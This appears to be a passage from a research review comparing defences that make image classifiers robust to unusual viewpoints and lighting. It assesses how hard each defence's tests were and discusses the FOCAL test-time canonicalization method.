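The next table shows how demanding each defence's tests were. A test with a new search looks for failures of the defended model itself.

| Defence and test | New objects? | New parameter range? | New search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, frontal photographs | Yes | Yes, other poses | Yes, worst of five photographs |
| Ho and colleagues, all 8 positions | Yes | No | Not reported |
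| Gokhale and colleagues, CLEVR-Singles | No, the same simple shapes | Yes, new positions | No |
| VIAT, held-out IM3D objects | Yes | None stated | Unclear |
| VIAT, ImageNet-V+ | Mostly not | None stated | No, a fixed set |
| VIAT, photographs | Yes | Depends on the dataset | No |

Only the defence with frontal photographs underwent all three kinds of test, and its accuracy under the small search was just 49.3 percent. The best defences have had easier tests. A harder test of VIAT would take little work. A researcher could exclude a quarter of all azimuths from training, then use GMVFool to search that quarter for each of the 100 held-out objects. At three minutes per object, the search would take five hours on one GPU.

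None of the defences in the table concerns lighting. IM3D can't easily fill this gap, because its search renders objects from NeRFs that keep the lighting of the original images. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* used a differentiable renderer to create training images under adversarial lighting, and tested the resulting classifier on photographs of oranges. Using photographs makes this a good test of whether training on rendered lighting helps with real lighting. But oranges are round and nearly uniform in colour, so the result may not apply to objects that cast shadows on themselves, such as a mug with a handle.

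### Changing the input instead of the model

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) presents FOCAL, a method that needs no defensive training. FOCAL generates several altered versions of each input picture, uses large pretrained models to select the one that looks most typical, and passes only that version to the classifier. For a mug on its side, the chosen version should ideally show the mug upright, so a classifier that recognizes canonical views can identify it without having trained on unusual ones.

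This largely avoids the need for millions of labelled renders, although researchers still need a varied set of objects to test the method. The method also takes extra time for every picture. The main difficulty is that a generator has to infer the hidden side of the object when it changes the viewpoint. If it treats the base of a mug as a plate, it may produce a very typical picture of a plate, which the classifier will confidently mislabel. A search for FOCAL's failures would therefore have to cover the generator and the choice of view as well as the classifier.
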